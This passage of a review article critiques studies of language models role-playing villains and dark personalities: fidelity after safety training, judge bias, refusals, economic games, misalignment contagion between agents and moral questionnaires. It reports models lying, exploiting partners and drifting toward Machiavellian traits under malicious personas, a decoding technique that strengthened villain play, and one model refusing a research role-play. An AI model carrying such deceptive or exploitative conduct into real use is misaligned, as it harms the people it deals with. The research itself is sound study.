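Yi and colleagues conclude that safety training causes the drop. They point to the Claude models, which have a reputation for strong safety training and ranked 10th, 12th, 14th and 16th as villains. But the two models below them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, have no such reputation, and nobody measured how much safety training each model had received. The four Claude scores are also only 0.06 to 0.14 below the average for all model versions.

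A scarcity of villains in training data might explain the last 0.09 of the drop, but not the 0.43 before it. Only 2.6% of portrayals in CoSER are villains, so if fiction in general resembles CoSER, models have been trained on far fewer villains than other characters. But egoists are more common in CoSER than paragons, and the largest drop comes at the egoists.

Testing the same model before and after safety training would give better evidence. Yi and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, but Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*. They wrote 211 character profiles to one template, about half of them moral and half immoral. Some were well-known characters, such as James Moriarty, and the rest were newly invented. Five open models played them in interviews and in longer scenes with three characters each, and GPT-4o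 judged the results. Immoral characters scored lower than moral ones in all five models. Whether a character was famous made little difference, which is another reason to doubt that models are simply unfamiliar with villains.

For one model, OLMo-3.1-32B, Jun and colleagues could repeat the test at successive stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning the model imitates sample replies. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) it learns from pairs of replies to favour the one that people would prefer. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Their scores for character fidelity in the longer scenes, on CoSER's own scale, were:

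| After which stage | Mostly moral cast | Mostly immoral cast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 2.44 |
| DPO | 16.67 | 7.01 | 9.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 15.24 | 7.58 | 7.66 |

DPO almost halved fidelity to immoral characters and left fidelity to moral ones roughly unchanged. This is much better evidence for Yi and colleagues' explanation than their own ranking is. But the result comes from one model, and it doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because DPO also trains the model in tone and helpfulness.

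Safety training may not fully explain the gaps either. The first gap in the table was not statistically significant, but the overall score, which also counts how human the characters seem and how good the story is, already had a significant gap of 4.53 before DPO. The sample replies used in fine-tuning could have caused that gap. Villains could also be harder to play because their profiles contain more conflict and manipulation, as Jun and colleagues acknowledge. Testing a base model would help separate these explanations, but neither group did so.

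Jun and colleagues also changed characters' morals while leaving their names, ages and appearances alone. When they turned moral profiles into immoral ones, Qwen3-235B's overall score in the longer scenes fell from 38.06 to 15.89. They take this as confirmation that the score depends on a character's morals and not its identity. But the original immoral characters had scored 29.66, far above the converted ones, so some of the drop must come from the conversion itself. Rewriting only the character's goal lowered the score to 25.95, which is also below that of the original villains, perhaps because a kind person with one wicked goal makes little sense as a character.

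Their most persuasive experiment against the idea that the models simply don't know how to play villains required no retraining. They ran each model on the full profile and on a copy without the immoral parts, then exaggerated the difference between the two sets of predictions as the model wrote. Fidelity in mostly immoral scenes rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small, so both models could evidently play villains better than they had been. The added villainy was mostly harmless, since a safety filter flagged fewer than 0.7% of the villains' lines as unsafe even after the change.

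### Whether a judge model can score a villain fairly

Judge models have had safety training too, so a judge might mark down a well-played villain for being unpleasant. The low score would then reflect the judge's bias more than the actor's performance. Knowing which character is the villain may also bias the judge's score.

In one test, Jun and colleagues interviewed five models in character and scored them with PersonaGym, a benchmark that averages five scores out of 5. Every model averaged 0.20 to 0.35 lower as immoral characters than as moral ones, mostly because one of the five scores is for "Toxicity Control". Qwen3-8B, for example, got 4.87 on that score as moral characters and 2.99 as immoral ones. On the other four, including the one for staying consistent with the persona, no model's scores for the two groups differed by more than 0.14. Without the toxicity score, the gap nearly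 disappears, and it reverses for two of the five models. Rudeness is in character for a villain, so the lower Toxicity Control scores are not evidence of poor acting.

The gap in the longer scenes is harder to dismiss, because it appears directly in the score for character fidelity. Jun and colleagues argue that their judge can't simply have been rewarding niceness, since it gave the exaggerated villains higher marks. That is a good argument against a large bias, but a judge with a smaller bias could mark all villains down somewhat and still give higher marks to those that were closer to their profiles.

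The best remedy is to have people do the scoring. Jun and colleagues had three annotators rate a fifth of the characters from 1 to 5 and told them not to reward or penalise a character's morals. In the longer scenes, moral characters averaged 3.19 for one model and 3.63 for the other, while immoral characters averaged 2.69 and 3.39. The judge also scored moral characters higher, but only one person rated each portrayal, so agreement between raters can't be measured. Yi and colleagues report no human ratings, so their villain ranking depends only on the judge's scores.

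Ghate and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5-mini, with human annotators across several roles. The judge agreed with each annotator on 76.1% of ratings, and the annotators agreed with each other on 77.0%. The judge was about as good as another person, but people disagreed nearly a quarter of the time. For a new villain experiment, it would be sensible to have two people score a few dozen transcripts, with the character's name and label removed, before relying on a model judge for the rest.

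The check is also worth repeating on the model used in the experiment. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025, and one version's score is a poor guide to the next version's. GLM-4.5 ranked 11th at playing villains, while its successor ranked first.

### What to do with runs that fail

Suppose that a researcher runs a model as a villain 100 times in a game where it can cheat its partner. (These figures are invented.) In 25 runs the model refuses to play, and in another 15 it turns the villain into a kind soul. In the remaining 60 it plays the part, and in 45 of those it cheats. None of the 40 failed runs involves any cheating. There are then two ways to state how much harm the villain does:

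$$\text{all runs: } \frac{45}{100} = 45\% \qquad \text{compliant runs: } \frac{45}{60} = 75\%$$

The figure for all runs measures what happens when somebody gives this model this profile, so it includes refusals. A developer needs this figure to judge how risky the prompt is, and it is also the one to compare with a control condition. If the model cheats in 10 of 100 runs with no persona, the profile raised cheating by 35 percentage points. Medical trials likewise count patients who never took their pills, because leaving them out would spoil the comparison between the groups.

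The cheating rate among compliant runs measures how the model behaves when it does play the villain, which matters more to someone who wants to simulate villains or study how a group copes with one. But the 60 compliant runs are not a random sample of the 100. If the model tends to drop the role when the stakes are high, the 75% mostly reflects low-stakes cheating. Had the model stayed in character in the other 40 runs, it might have cheated in none of them or all of them, so the rate with full compliance could be anywhere from 45% to 85%.

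Subtracting the control's 10% from the compliant runs' 75% is therefore risky, because the control group includes runs in which the model would have refused to play a villain if asked. The researcher has no way to identify and remove those runs.

It is best to count refusals separately from cases where the model plays a villain too kindly. A kind villain still makes a choice in the game, but a refusal leaves no choice to record, so a researcher who treats refusals as honest play should say so. The two failures also need different fixes, since a less alarming scenario might stop the refusals but probably won't make the villain less kind.

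The check must not use the behaviour that the experiment measures. If the researcher discards every run in which the villain played fair, the villain will, by construction, cheat in 100% of the 45 remaining runs. Such a check could also misjudge a cunning villain, who might play honestly for nine rounds to win the partner's trust and then cheat in the tenth. The separate scene with the shopkeeper avoids these problems, as long as the scorer hasn't seen the game.

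The researcher should also set the pass mark in advance, whether it is a yes-or-no verdict or a cut-off such as 0.7 on a consistency score, and apply the same mark to heroes and villains. With a stricter mark, the model stays closer to the villain character in the runs that pass, but there are fewer of them and they are less typical of the model. If 98 hero runs and 60 villain runs pass, the researcher should report both numbers with the results.

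It is reasonable to revise the profile so that more runs pass, as long as this happens before the main experiment and the final text is then tested on fresh runs. Revising it until nearly every run passes is riskier, because a model that keeps softening its villain will often respond only to increasingly blunt instructions. Once the profile tells the model to cheat, the game measures whether the model follows instructions.

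## Measuring behaviour in economic games and groups of agents

Moves in an economic game can simply be counted, because the model picks one of a few options with known payoffs. Scoring a villain's speech requires a judge, which may be biased. A recorded choice is also better evidence of conduct than prose, since a character can praise fairness and then keep the money. But no real money changes hands, and several motives can lead to the same move.

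### Two games and what a move reveals

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Ferraz and colleagues used €40 and allowed only two divisions:

| Proposal | If the responder accepts | If the responder rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | €20 each | Nothing for either |
| 80:20 | €32 for the proposer, €8 for the responder | Nothing for either |

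A responder who cares only about money will accept the €8. Rejecting it costs the responder €8 and the proposer €32, so it is a fairly cheap way to punish greed. The risk of rejection also makes the proposer's choice harder to interpret. If the responder accepts the 80:20 split with probability $q$, the proposer earns $32q$ euros on average, which is more than the safe €20 from an even split when $q > 0.625$. An egoist who expects $q$ to be lower than that will offer half, as a generous person would.

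The prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem when the same two players play it repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the partner plays *tit for tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, a player who always defects earns 5 once and 1 nine times, for a total of 14. Always cooperating earns 30, and defecting only in the last round earns 32. A selfish player who plans ahead may therefore cooperate for the first nine rounds, just as an altruistic player would.

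### Offers follow the profile, responses hardly do

Ferraz and colleagues gave their five dark-personality profiles, from the considerate D1 to the ruthless D5, to 17 open models. These were small models of 1 to 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and ranged in age from a version of Llama 2, from 2023, to Qwen 3, from 2025. Responders always faced the 80:20 offer. The pooled results were:

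| | D1 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposers who offered half | 91% | 42% | 18% | 17% |
| Responders who accepted €8 | 69% | 92% | 86% | 75% |

The profile changed the models' offers. Among 4,166 people who had played the same game, 90% of proposers with the lowest dark-trait scores offered half, compared with 34% of those with the highest. The models' offers changed in the same direction as people's, but more steeply.

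The offers hardly change between D4 and D5, although D5 adds that the character may enjoy other people's suffering. A proposer who takes €32 cannot be any crueller, so the offers can distinguish an egoist from a kind person but not from a villain.

Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the profiles changed offers but not responses. Responses did change, by up to 23 points, but they rose and then fell, leaving a net difference of only about 6 points between D1 and D5. They favour the explanation that personality has little influence on a responder, whose incentives are explicit (€8 or nothing), whereas a proposer has to guess how the other player will react. They suspect that the fall after D3 comes from safety training that resists very selfish characters.

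The proposers were extremely selfish at D5, which is hard to reconcile with the safety explanation. A simpler possibility is that the profiles don't imply any particular response. D1 is told to value fairness, which is a reason to punish a greedy offer, but also to cooperate, which is a reason to accept it. D5 wants money but may also enjoy making another player lose €32. If some models act on one motive and some on the other, the average will be fairly flat even though every model is in character.

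Stronger profiles did produce a trend in a further test on five models. D5 responders read that taking €8 was "objectively better" than taking nothing, while D1 responders read that they felt compelled to act against unfair treatment. The correlation between darkness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. But these profiles are close to direct instructions to accept or reject the offer, and they moved every model's acceptance rates further from the human rates.

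The comparison with humans is less reliable for responders. Ferraz and colleagues state in their introduction that people with darker personalities accept unfair offers more readily, but in their results the same people reject them more often. Models and people have almost identical overall acceptance rates (80% and 81%), but that doesn't help much when it is unclear which way darker personalities affect people's decisions.

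The overall rates of equal offers, 49% for models and 81% for people, also can't be compared fairly, because a fifth of the model proposers were D5 characters and few people can have scored that high. If many had, the human average would have been much closer to the darkest group's 34%.

### What the models wrote about their choices

Each model also had to justify its decision in a sentence or two. Between D1 and D5, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%, and "cooperation" fell from 62% to 0.2%, while "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. Responders' wording also changed steadily, but self-interested language correlated at only 0.37 with their decisions, compared with 0.89 with selfish offers. A researcher who read only the responders' explanations would have thought that the profiles worked very well.

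Ferraz and colleagues take this as evidence that the models reason in line with the profile but something stops them from acting on it. However, the models had to give their decision before their justification, so the written reasons can't have guided the choice. They may be what a D5 character would say about whichever option the model had picked.

### The model can matter more than the profile

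All 17 models made fewer fair offers as the profile got darker, but some hardly changed. Averaged over the five profiles, fair offers ranged from 2% for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 94% for a small DeepSeek model. Five models accepted every offer under every profile. Differences between models accounted for 42% of the variance in responses to offers, and the profile for 4%. Of the variance in the offers themselves, the profile accounted for 37% and the model for 23%. In both roles, at least another fifth came from differences in how models reacted to particular profiles.

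Ferraz and colleagues also ran a smaller test on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, two OpenAI models from 2025. As proposers, both offered half every time at D1 and D2 and never at D3, D4 or D5. The result at D3 is odd, because that profile describes someone who balances self-interest with the interests of others. The profiles were meant as a scale, but equal offers did not decline gradually along it. As a responder, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer.

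### Cooperation in repeated games

*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* tested whether 20 invented characters would behave differently over 15 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed "split" and "steal". The characters include Miguel, a history student who refuses to take advantage of anyone, and Pedro, a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit, but none is really a villain. Four small open models played the characters: Phi-4 (2024), Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 3B (both 2025), and Gemma 4 E4B (2026). Their partner was always GPT-4.1 mini (2025), which had no character and no instructions about strategy. Before each move, the players exchanged a few sentences in European Portuguese.

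Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral split in every round of most sessions, whichever character they were playing, so a selfish profile had little visible effect on them. The two Gemma models varied much more, sometimes retaliating after a steal and sometimes never forgiving one.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, sort the characters into five groups by personality. The prosocial and principled groups were the most cooperative, as expected. The "analytical" group had the fewest mutual splits, fewer even than the "self-interested" group. But the analytical group has only two members, and one is André, an economics student who loves to gamble. His recklessness could account for much of the group's result.

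The experiment is too small to show much about individual characters. There were 160 sessions and 160 combinations of twenty characters, four models and two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is), so each combination ran once. The 15 rounds in a session are not independent observations, because one early betrayal can affect all the later moves.

Each character has eight sessions in total, but four of them are with models that nearly always split. Differences between characters therefore depend mostly on the other four. Suppose that the share of rounds in which a Gemma model splits varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented but plausible figure). The standard error for one character is then

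$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{4}} = 15 \text{ points}$$

and the standard error of the difference between two characters is about 21 points. A gap of 30 points between Miguel and Pedro could easily be chance. The study's ranking of all 20 characters by how often they exploited their partner is therefore not worth much. The contrast between models is sturdier, since each model played 40 sessions.

The cause of the 74% cooperation rate is also unclear because no model played without a character. The cooperation could be the models' default, an effect of the mostly decent characters, or a result of the partner's friendliness. Ministral also often announced its move at the end of its conversational turn, so the partner could respond to a move that was supposed to be hidden.

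### Setting agreeableness to its lowest value

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment, in which the partner's strategy is fixed. GPT-3.5-turbo (2023), GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (2025) played ten-round games against five simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one played tit for tat. The fifth, called grim trigger, cooperated until the model defected and then defected for the rest of the game. Each model played each program 100 times per condition.

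The profiles used the *Big Five*, a standard set of personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The models first completed a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. All three scored about 4.25 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with a human average of 3.66. Sakai and colleagues then told each model its own scores, and in a further test changed one trait at a time to 1 or 5.

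Telling the models their own personality scores made them more cooperative. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated more with the programs that defected or chose at random, which lost them points. GPT-5 had often cooperated until the last round and then defected, but when given a description of its own personality, it cooperated almost all the time with the three programs that were willing to cooperate. Although this profile only described the model as it already was, it included a sentence saying that the model was "generally cooperative and trusting", which is quite a strong hint to choose the button labelled "Cooperate".

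The hint is even stronger at extreme scores. Sakai and colleagues' preprint gives the full text of the profile for the lowest agreeableness score, which describes the model as highly competitive and strongly prioritising self-interest. With this profile, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any of the five programs. GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less than before but didn't stop completely. No other trait had as large or consistent an effect as agreeableness.

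Sakai and colleagues argue that the models weren't just matching words in the profile to words in the game, because they adjusted to their opponents. The agreeable characters did adjust. GPT-5 in particular played cautiously against the program that always defected, even when its agreeableness was set to 5. But at the lowest setting GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not adjust at all, so the argument fails for the characters closest to a villain.

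Sakai and colleagues also write that the models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour, and suggest safety training as a possible reason. Their own results contradict this, because defecting ten times on a program that always cooperates is clearly exploitative. It earns 50 points and leaves the partner with none, when mutual cooperation would have given them 30 each.

Constant defection isn't very clever, though. The prompt told the models to get as many points as possible, but this strategy earns 14 points against tit for tat or grim trigger, less than half of what cooperation would have earned. A self-interested player who didn't know its opponent might have started by cooperating to see how it responded. Models playing fictional villains are often openly aggressive when they should be scheming, and these two seem to have made a similar mistake in choosing their moves.

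There is some evidence that the effect of agreeableness doesn't depend on putting the word "cooperative" in the prompt. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) describes a test in which researchers changed the models' agreeableness by altering their internal activity. More agreeable models were again easier to exploit, and they lied less when the players could talk before acting.

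### Agreeable people and agreeable models

A model can respond strongly to a trait and still behave unlike people who have it. *Assessing Social Alignment* (Zakazov, Boronski and colleagues, 2024) compared models' responses to traits with the behaviour of people who have them, using the ultimatum game and a simulation of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. In Milgram's study, an experimenter tells the participant, called the teacher, to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. At 315 volts the learner pounds on the wall and stops answering. Milgram wanted to know how many participants would continue.

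Zakazov and colleagues varied two traits in each setting and compared the direction of the effect with earlier findings on people:

| Setting and trait | People with more of the trait | Models told they have more of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, agreeableness | Accept unfair offers more | Accept more |
| Ultimatum game, openness | Accept unfair offers more | Accept less |
| Milgram, agreeableness | Give stronger shocks | Stop earlier |
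| Milgram, conscientiousness | Give stronger shocks | No significant change |

Only one of the four effects matches. The ultimatum game results come from seven models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. The Milgram results come from GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

Agreeableness affected GPT-4o more than the other models in the Milgram setting. On average, GPT-4o stopped at shock level 29 with no assigned personality, 34 as the least agreeable teacher and 6 as the most agreeable. All the most agreeable teachers stopped before the learner began pounding on the wall.

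Agreeable people may give stronger shocks because they find it hard to refuse the experimenter standing next to them. The models' agreeable teachers instead worried about the learner and apologised for the shocks. Zakazov and colleagues think agreeableness stood in for how "good" or "evil" the teacher was. If so, a researcher can assign what looks like an ordinary personality trait and get a hero or a villain. That would also help explain why agreeableness mattered so much more than the other traits in the prisoner's dilemma.

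The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. The human findings are correlations among people with ordinary personalities, whereas the prompts described teachers as extremely high or low in every adjective linked to the trait. Nobody knows what a person that agreeable would do. The Milgram setting also relies less on recorded choices than the games do, because the model continued a story and a judge model decided whether the teacher had stopped or hesitated.

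Older and newer versions of a model can behave differently even under the same name. Zakazov and colleagues compared the versions of GPT-4o released in May and August 2024. The August version was less likely to give shocks, and the instruction to be agreeable affected it much more. They also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025, but had to exclude it because it kept apologising that it couldn't pretend. Their results therefore cover only models that would play the teacher.

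### Groups with a malicious player

In a group, a villain might also change how the other players behave. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* looked for this effect in groups of three. All three prompts begin by telling the model that it is a competitive game player, and the rest depends on the persona:

- The default player gets only instructions to read the rules and follow the required format.
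- The benevolent player wants to win but also values cooperation, honesty and the well-being of others.
- The malicious player should win by any means necessary, place no value on cooperation or other people's well-being, and lie if that helps.

Each game lasted five rounds. In every round the players sent one short message and then chose separately how to treat each opponent. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt, and the payoffs for one pair of players were as follows, with the player's own payoff first:

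| | Both cooperate | Player defects, other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | 6, 6 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In chicken, defecting is the better choice only if the other player gives way. The stag hunt is normally a game about trust, because a player who expects cooperation does best to cooperate too. But under the rules used here, the highest total score won, and defecting on a cooperator put a player 3 points ahead. In one of the published transcripts, a player defects in the first round after everyone has agreed to hunt the stag. So all three games rewarded beating the other players.

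The researchers measured only the default player. Before and after each game, it answered yes-or-no questions about 12 traits, such as Machiavellianism and agreeableness, and its score for a trait was the percentage of answers that fitted it. They compared groups of three default players with mixed groups containing one player of each kind. The default player's scores changed by these numbers of percentage points:

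| Model | Machiavellianism, all default | Machiavellianism, mixed | Agreeableness, all default | Agreeableness, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | +6 | +36 | −17 | −32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | +14 | +25 | −9 | −15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (2024) | −9 | −8 | +4 | +3 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Across the four antisocial traits, Llama's scores changed by about 25 points more in the mixed group than in the default group. The difference was 9 points for DeepSeek and less than 2 for the other two models. The malicious player therefore seems to have had a substantial effect on Llama, a moderate effect on DeepSeek and almost none on the others. The significance tests compare scores before and after play, so they don't directly test the difference between mixed and default groups.

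"Contagion" is a strong word for this. The mixed group contained both a malicious and a benevolent player, so a group with one malicious and two default players would have been a cleaner comparison with the default group. The default player also answered the final questions with the whole game still in its context. If another player had just lied to it for five rounds, its agreement that deception is sometimes useful may have been a reaction to that game. The experiment does not show that the change would last into a new conversation, or that the default player began to lie or defect more.

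The researchers tried two remedies in the mixed groups. One was to repeat the default player's prompt before every turn, but Llama's psychopathy score then rose by 46 points instead of 35. They suggest this happened because the prompt leaves out the model's own prosocial traits. The prompt's opening words, "You are a competitive game player", may matter more, since they were repeated every turn.

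The other remedy added statements that the model had mostly agreed with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness and respect. This reduced the rise in Llama's psychopathy score to 1 point, and its agreeableness fell by only 6 points instead of 32. But the statements came from the same questions that the researchers used to measure the traits. A model that has just read that it believes in kindness will probably say so when asked, whatever it does in the game. In three of the four models, the default players won more often with these statements than with the repeated prompt, but win rates don't show whether they played fairly. Comparing how often they defected under each remedy would be a better test.

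## Measuring moral judgements given in answer to questionnaires

Giving a moral questionnaire to a model playing a character takes much less work than having it play ten rounds of a game. The answers are numbers on a fixed scale, so researchers can compare hundreds of characters without a judge model. However, the answers record only what a character claims to value, and a villain has good reason to lie about that.

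### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Psychologists use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to find out what people consider when they judge right and wrong. It has 30 questions, six for each of five "foundations": harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant each consideration is to their moral judgements, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). In the second half, they rate how much they agree with each statement, also from 0 to 5. The score for each foundation is the average of its ratings.

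The questionnaire gives no overall score for goodness. Someone who scores low on authority and purity may simply be a liberal, and a lawful evil tyrant could well score higher on authority than a chaotic good rebel. A villain should stand out mainly by low scores on harm and fairness.

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the questionnaire to 15 models from 2024 and 2025. Each prompt told the model to role-play a persona, described in about a line, and asked only one question, so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The model had to give its rating first and then explain it. With 100 personas and ten repetitions of every question, each model received 30,000 requests.

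None of the 100 personas has an ethical label. They come from a large existing collection and include a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora and a jazz pianist who likes gospel music. Even so, some of them changed the answers a lot. Costa and colleagues picked out three that moved the profile in different directions, and these are the average scores across models:

| | No persona | Christmas traditionalist | Galatasaray football fan | Sceptical statistician |
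|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.11 | 4.20 | 4.12 | 2.91 |
| Fairness | 4.41 | 3.61 | 4.66 | 3.51 |
| Loyalty | 2.53 | 3.96 | 4.74 | 1.63 |
| Authority | 2.55 | 4.58 | 3.18 | 1.64 |
| Purity | 1.95 | 4.40 | 3.03 | 1.02 |

The first profile describes the character only as a traditionalist who firmly believes Christmas should be celebrated just in December. The models apparently generalized this to a broadly conservative outlook, and the purity score more than doubled. The statistician is only cautious about misreading the results of a mathematical technique, yet the harm score fell by 1.2 points. Incidental details in a villain's profile could have similar effects.

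### Susceptibility and robustness

Costa and colleagues measure *moral susceptibility*, which is how much a model's ratings differ between personas, and *moral robustness*, which is how little the ratings differ when the same persona is asked the same question again.

For persona $p$ and question $q$, let $\mu_{pq}$ be the average rating and $\sigma_{pq}$ the standard deviation over repetitions. With $|P|$ personas and $|Q|$ questions, robustness is

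$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p}\sum_{q}\sigma_{pq}$$

Susceptibility starts from the spread of the personas' averages on each question. If $\bar\mu_q$ is the average of $\mu_{pq}$ over all personas, then

$$\tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p}(\mu_{pq}-\bar\mu_q)^2}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_q \tau_q$$

Suppose that a model answers two questions three times each as a hero and as a villain. (These ratings are invented.)

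| Persona and question | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero, harm | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Hero, authority | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Villain, harm | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Villain, authority | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average standard deviation is $(0+1+1+0)/4 = 0.5$, so $R = 1/0.5 = 2$. On the harm question the two averages, 5 and 1, each lie 2 points from their midpoint, so $\tau = 2$. On the authority question they are 3 and 1, so $\tau = 1$. Susceptibility is the average of the two:

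$$S = \frac{2+1}{2} = 1.5$$

Swapping the hero's answers with the villain's would leave both measures unchanged. Susceptibility therefore shows whether the personas answered differently, but not whether each answered as it should. The names are also a little misleading. "Susceptible" sounds like a fault, but a model told to role-play ought to change its answers. A "robust" model needn't resist the persona, since one that condemned harm every time as the hero and approved of it every time as the villain would have perfect robustness.

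### What the fifteen models did

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest robustness, about 108, and DeepSeek V3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast had the lowest, about 3.3. This 33-fold difference is less dramatic in terms of ratings. When one rating in ten is a point away from the other nine, the standard deviation is 0.32. Grok 4's average standard deviation of 0.30 would result if this happened for nearly every combination of persona and question, and Claude's 0.009 if it happened for about 3% of them. So even the least robust models were fairly consistent. But Costa and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes output nearly deterministic, and the models' robustness falls quickly as the temperature rises.

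Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest possible value is 2.5, which would occur if half the personas answered 0 and half answered 5 on every question. The two measures were essentially uncorrelated across models.

Model family (models from the same developer) accounted for 96% of the variance in robustness on a logarithmic scale, while size had no systematic effect. Costa and colleagues conclude that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the later stages of training that include safety training. But models in a family usually have similar pre-training data too, so the differences between families could come from pre-training, post-training or both.

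*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* reports that susceptibility does not depend on model family and concludes that it comes mainly from pre-training. The evidence for this is weak. Family accounted for 54% of the variance in susceptibility, compared with the 36% expected on average if the 15 models were sorted into six families at random. The family effect was not statistically significant, but with so few models, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Larger models within a family tended to be slightly more susceptible, although this could also be chance ($p = 0.15$). An earlier version of the paper called the size effect clear.

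In all 15 models, personas changed the purity ratings more than the harm or fairness ratings, probably because personas such as tour guides and football fans mostly agree that cruelty is wrong. Including villains should produce more variation on harm, which might change how the models rank for susceptibility. We therefore may not be able to tell from the published ranking which models would respond most to an ethical label.

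### Good and evil characters facing dilemmas

In *When AI “possesses” personality*, Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 4.0, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, characters defined by four good traits (integrity, altruism, kindness and tolerance) or four evil ones (cruelty, hypocrisy, slander and treachery). Each trait could be high or low.

The first study was a manipulation check, in which the models filled in personality scales. Both models took on the traits they were assigned. GPT-4's cruelty score was 1.03 out of 5 with no role and 4.93 when the profile specified high cruelty, and ERNIE's rose from 1.86 to 4.94. Specifying high integrity barely changed either model's integrity score, because both already scored at least 4.9 with no role.

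In the second study, the models and 370 people responded to moral dilemmas. The classic dilemma of this kind asks whether to break a moral rule, for example by killing one person to save five. Someone who agrees to do it might care a great deal about the five or very little about killing. To tell these apart, the scoring method uses several versions of each dilemma, in which the rule may forbid the action or require it, and the benefits may or may not outweigh the costs. It produces four numbers:

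- $C$ is how much more often the respondent acts when the benefits outweigh the costs.
- $N$ is how much more often the respondent acts when a moral rule requires the action than when one forbids it.
- $A$ is how often the respondent acts overall.
- $U$ is how often the respondent breaks a rule for the greater good, as in the classic dilemma.

The averages were:

| | People | GPT-4, good | GPT-4, evil | ERNIE, good | ERNIE, evil |
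|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ (consequences) | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| $N$ (moral rules) | 0.31 | 0.39 | −0.21 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| $A$ (action) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| $U$ (utilitarian choices) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

GPT-4's evil characters made almost twice as many utilitarian choices as its good ones. They were no more sensitive to consequences, though. The averages fit the relation $U \approx A + C/2 - N/2$, so the rise in $U$ breaks down as

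$$\Delta U \approx 0.05 + \frac{0}{2} + \frac{0.60}{2} = 0.35$$

Nearly all of it comes from $N$, which turned negative, meaning that the evil characters acted more often when a rule forbade the action than when one required it. A researcher who used only the classic dilemma could have mistaken these characters for people who want to save as many lives as possible.

GPT-4's good and evil characters differ by about one standard deviation in $N$ and about 0.9 in $U$. Jiao and colleagues report effect sizes ($\eta^2$) of 0.23 and 0.24 for these measures, but those figures cover all five groups, including the people, so they don't isolate the effect of good and evil profiles. A saint and a thorough villain would probably differ by more than one standard deviation, because half of the characters in each group of 208 responses had the low level of any given trait. Half of the "evil" characters,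 for example, were low in cruelty.

ERNIE's answers to the dilemmas were practically the same for good and evil characters, even though it had passed the manipulation check. The level of a trait also made little difference. Among evil characters, the correlation between cruelty and $N$ was −0.61 in GPT-4 and −0.03 in ERNIE. Jiao and colleagues conclude that good and evil roles significantly affect the moral judgements of language models, but of these two models, that is really true only of GPT-4.

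Ordinary personality traits can also change such answers. *Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 made fewer utilitarian choices when given profiles high in honesty and humility, agreeableness or conscientiousness. It is odd that ERNIE 3.5 responded to these traits when the newer ERNIE 4.0 hardly responded to cruelty. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a persona's political views affected GPT-4o's judgements more than its age or country did. The model judged people most harshly as an authoritarian right-wing character and more leniently as a libertarian left-wing one.

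### Why a changed answer need not mean changed conduct

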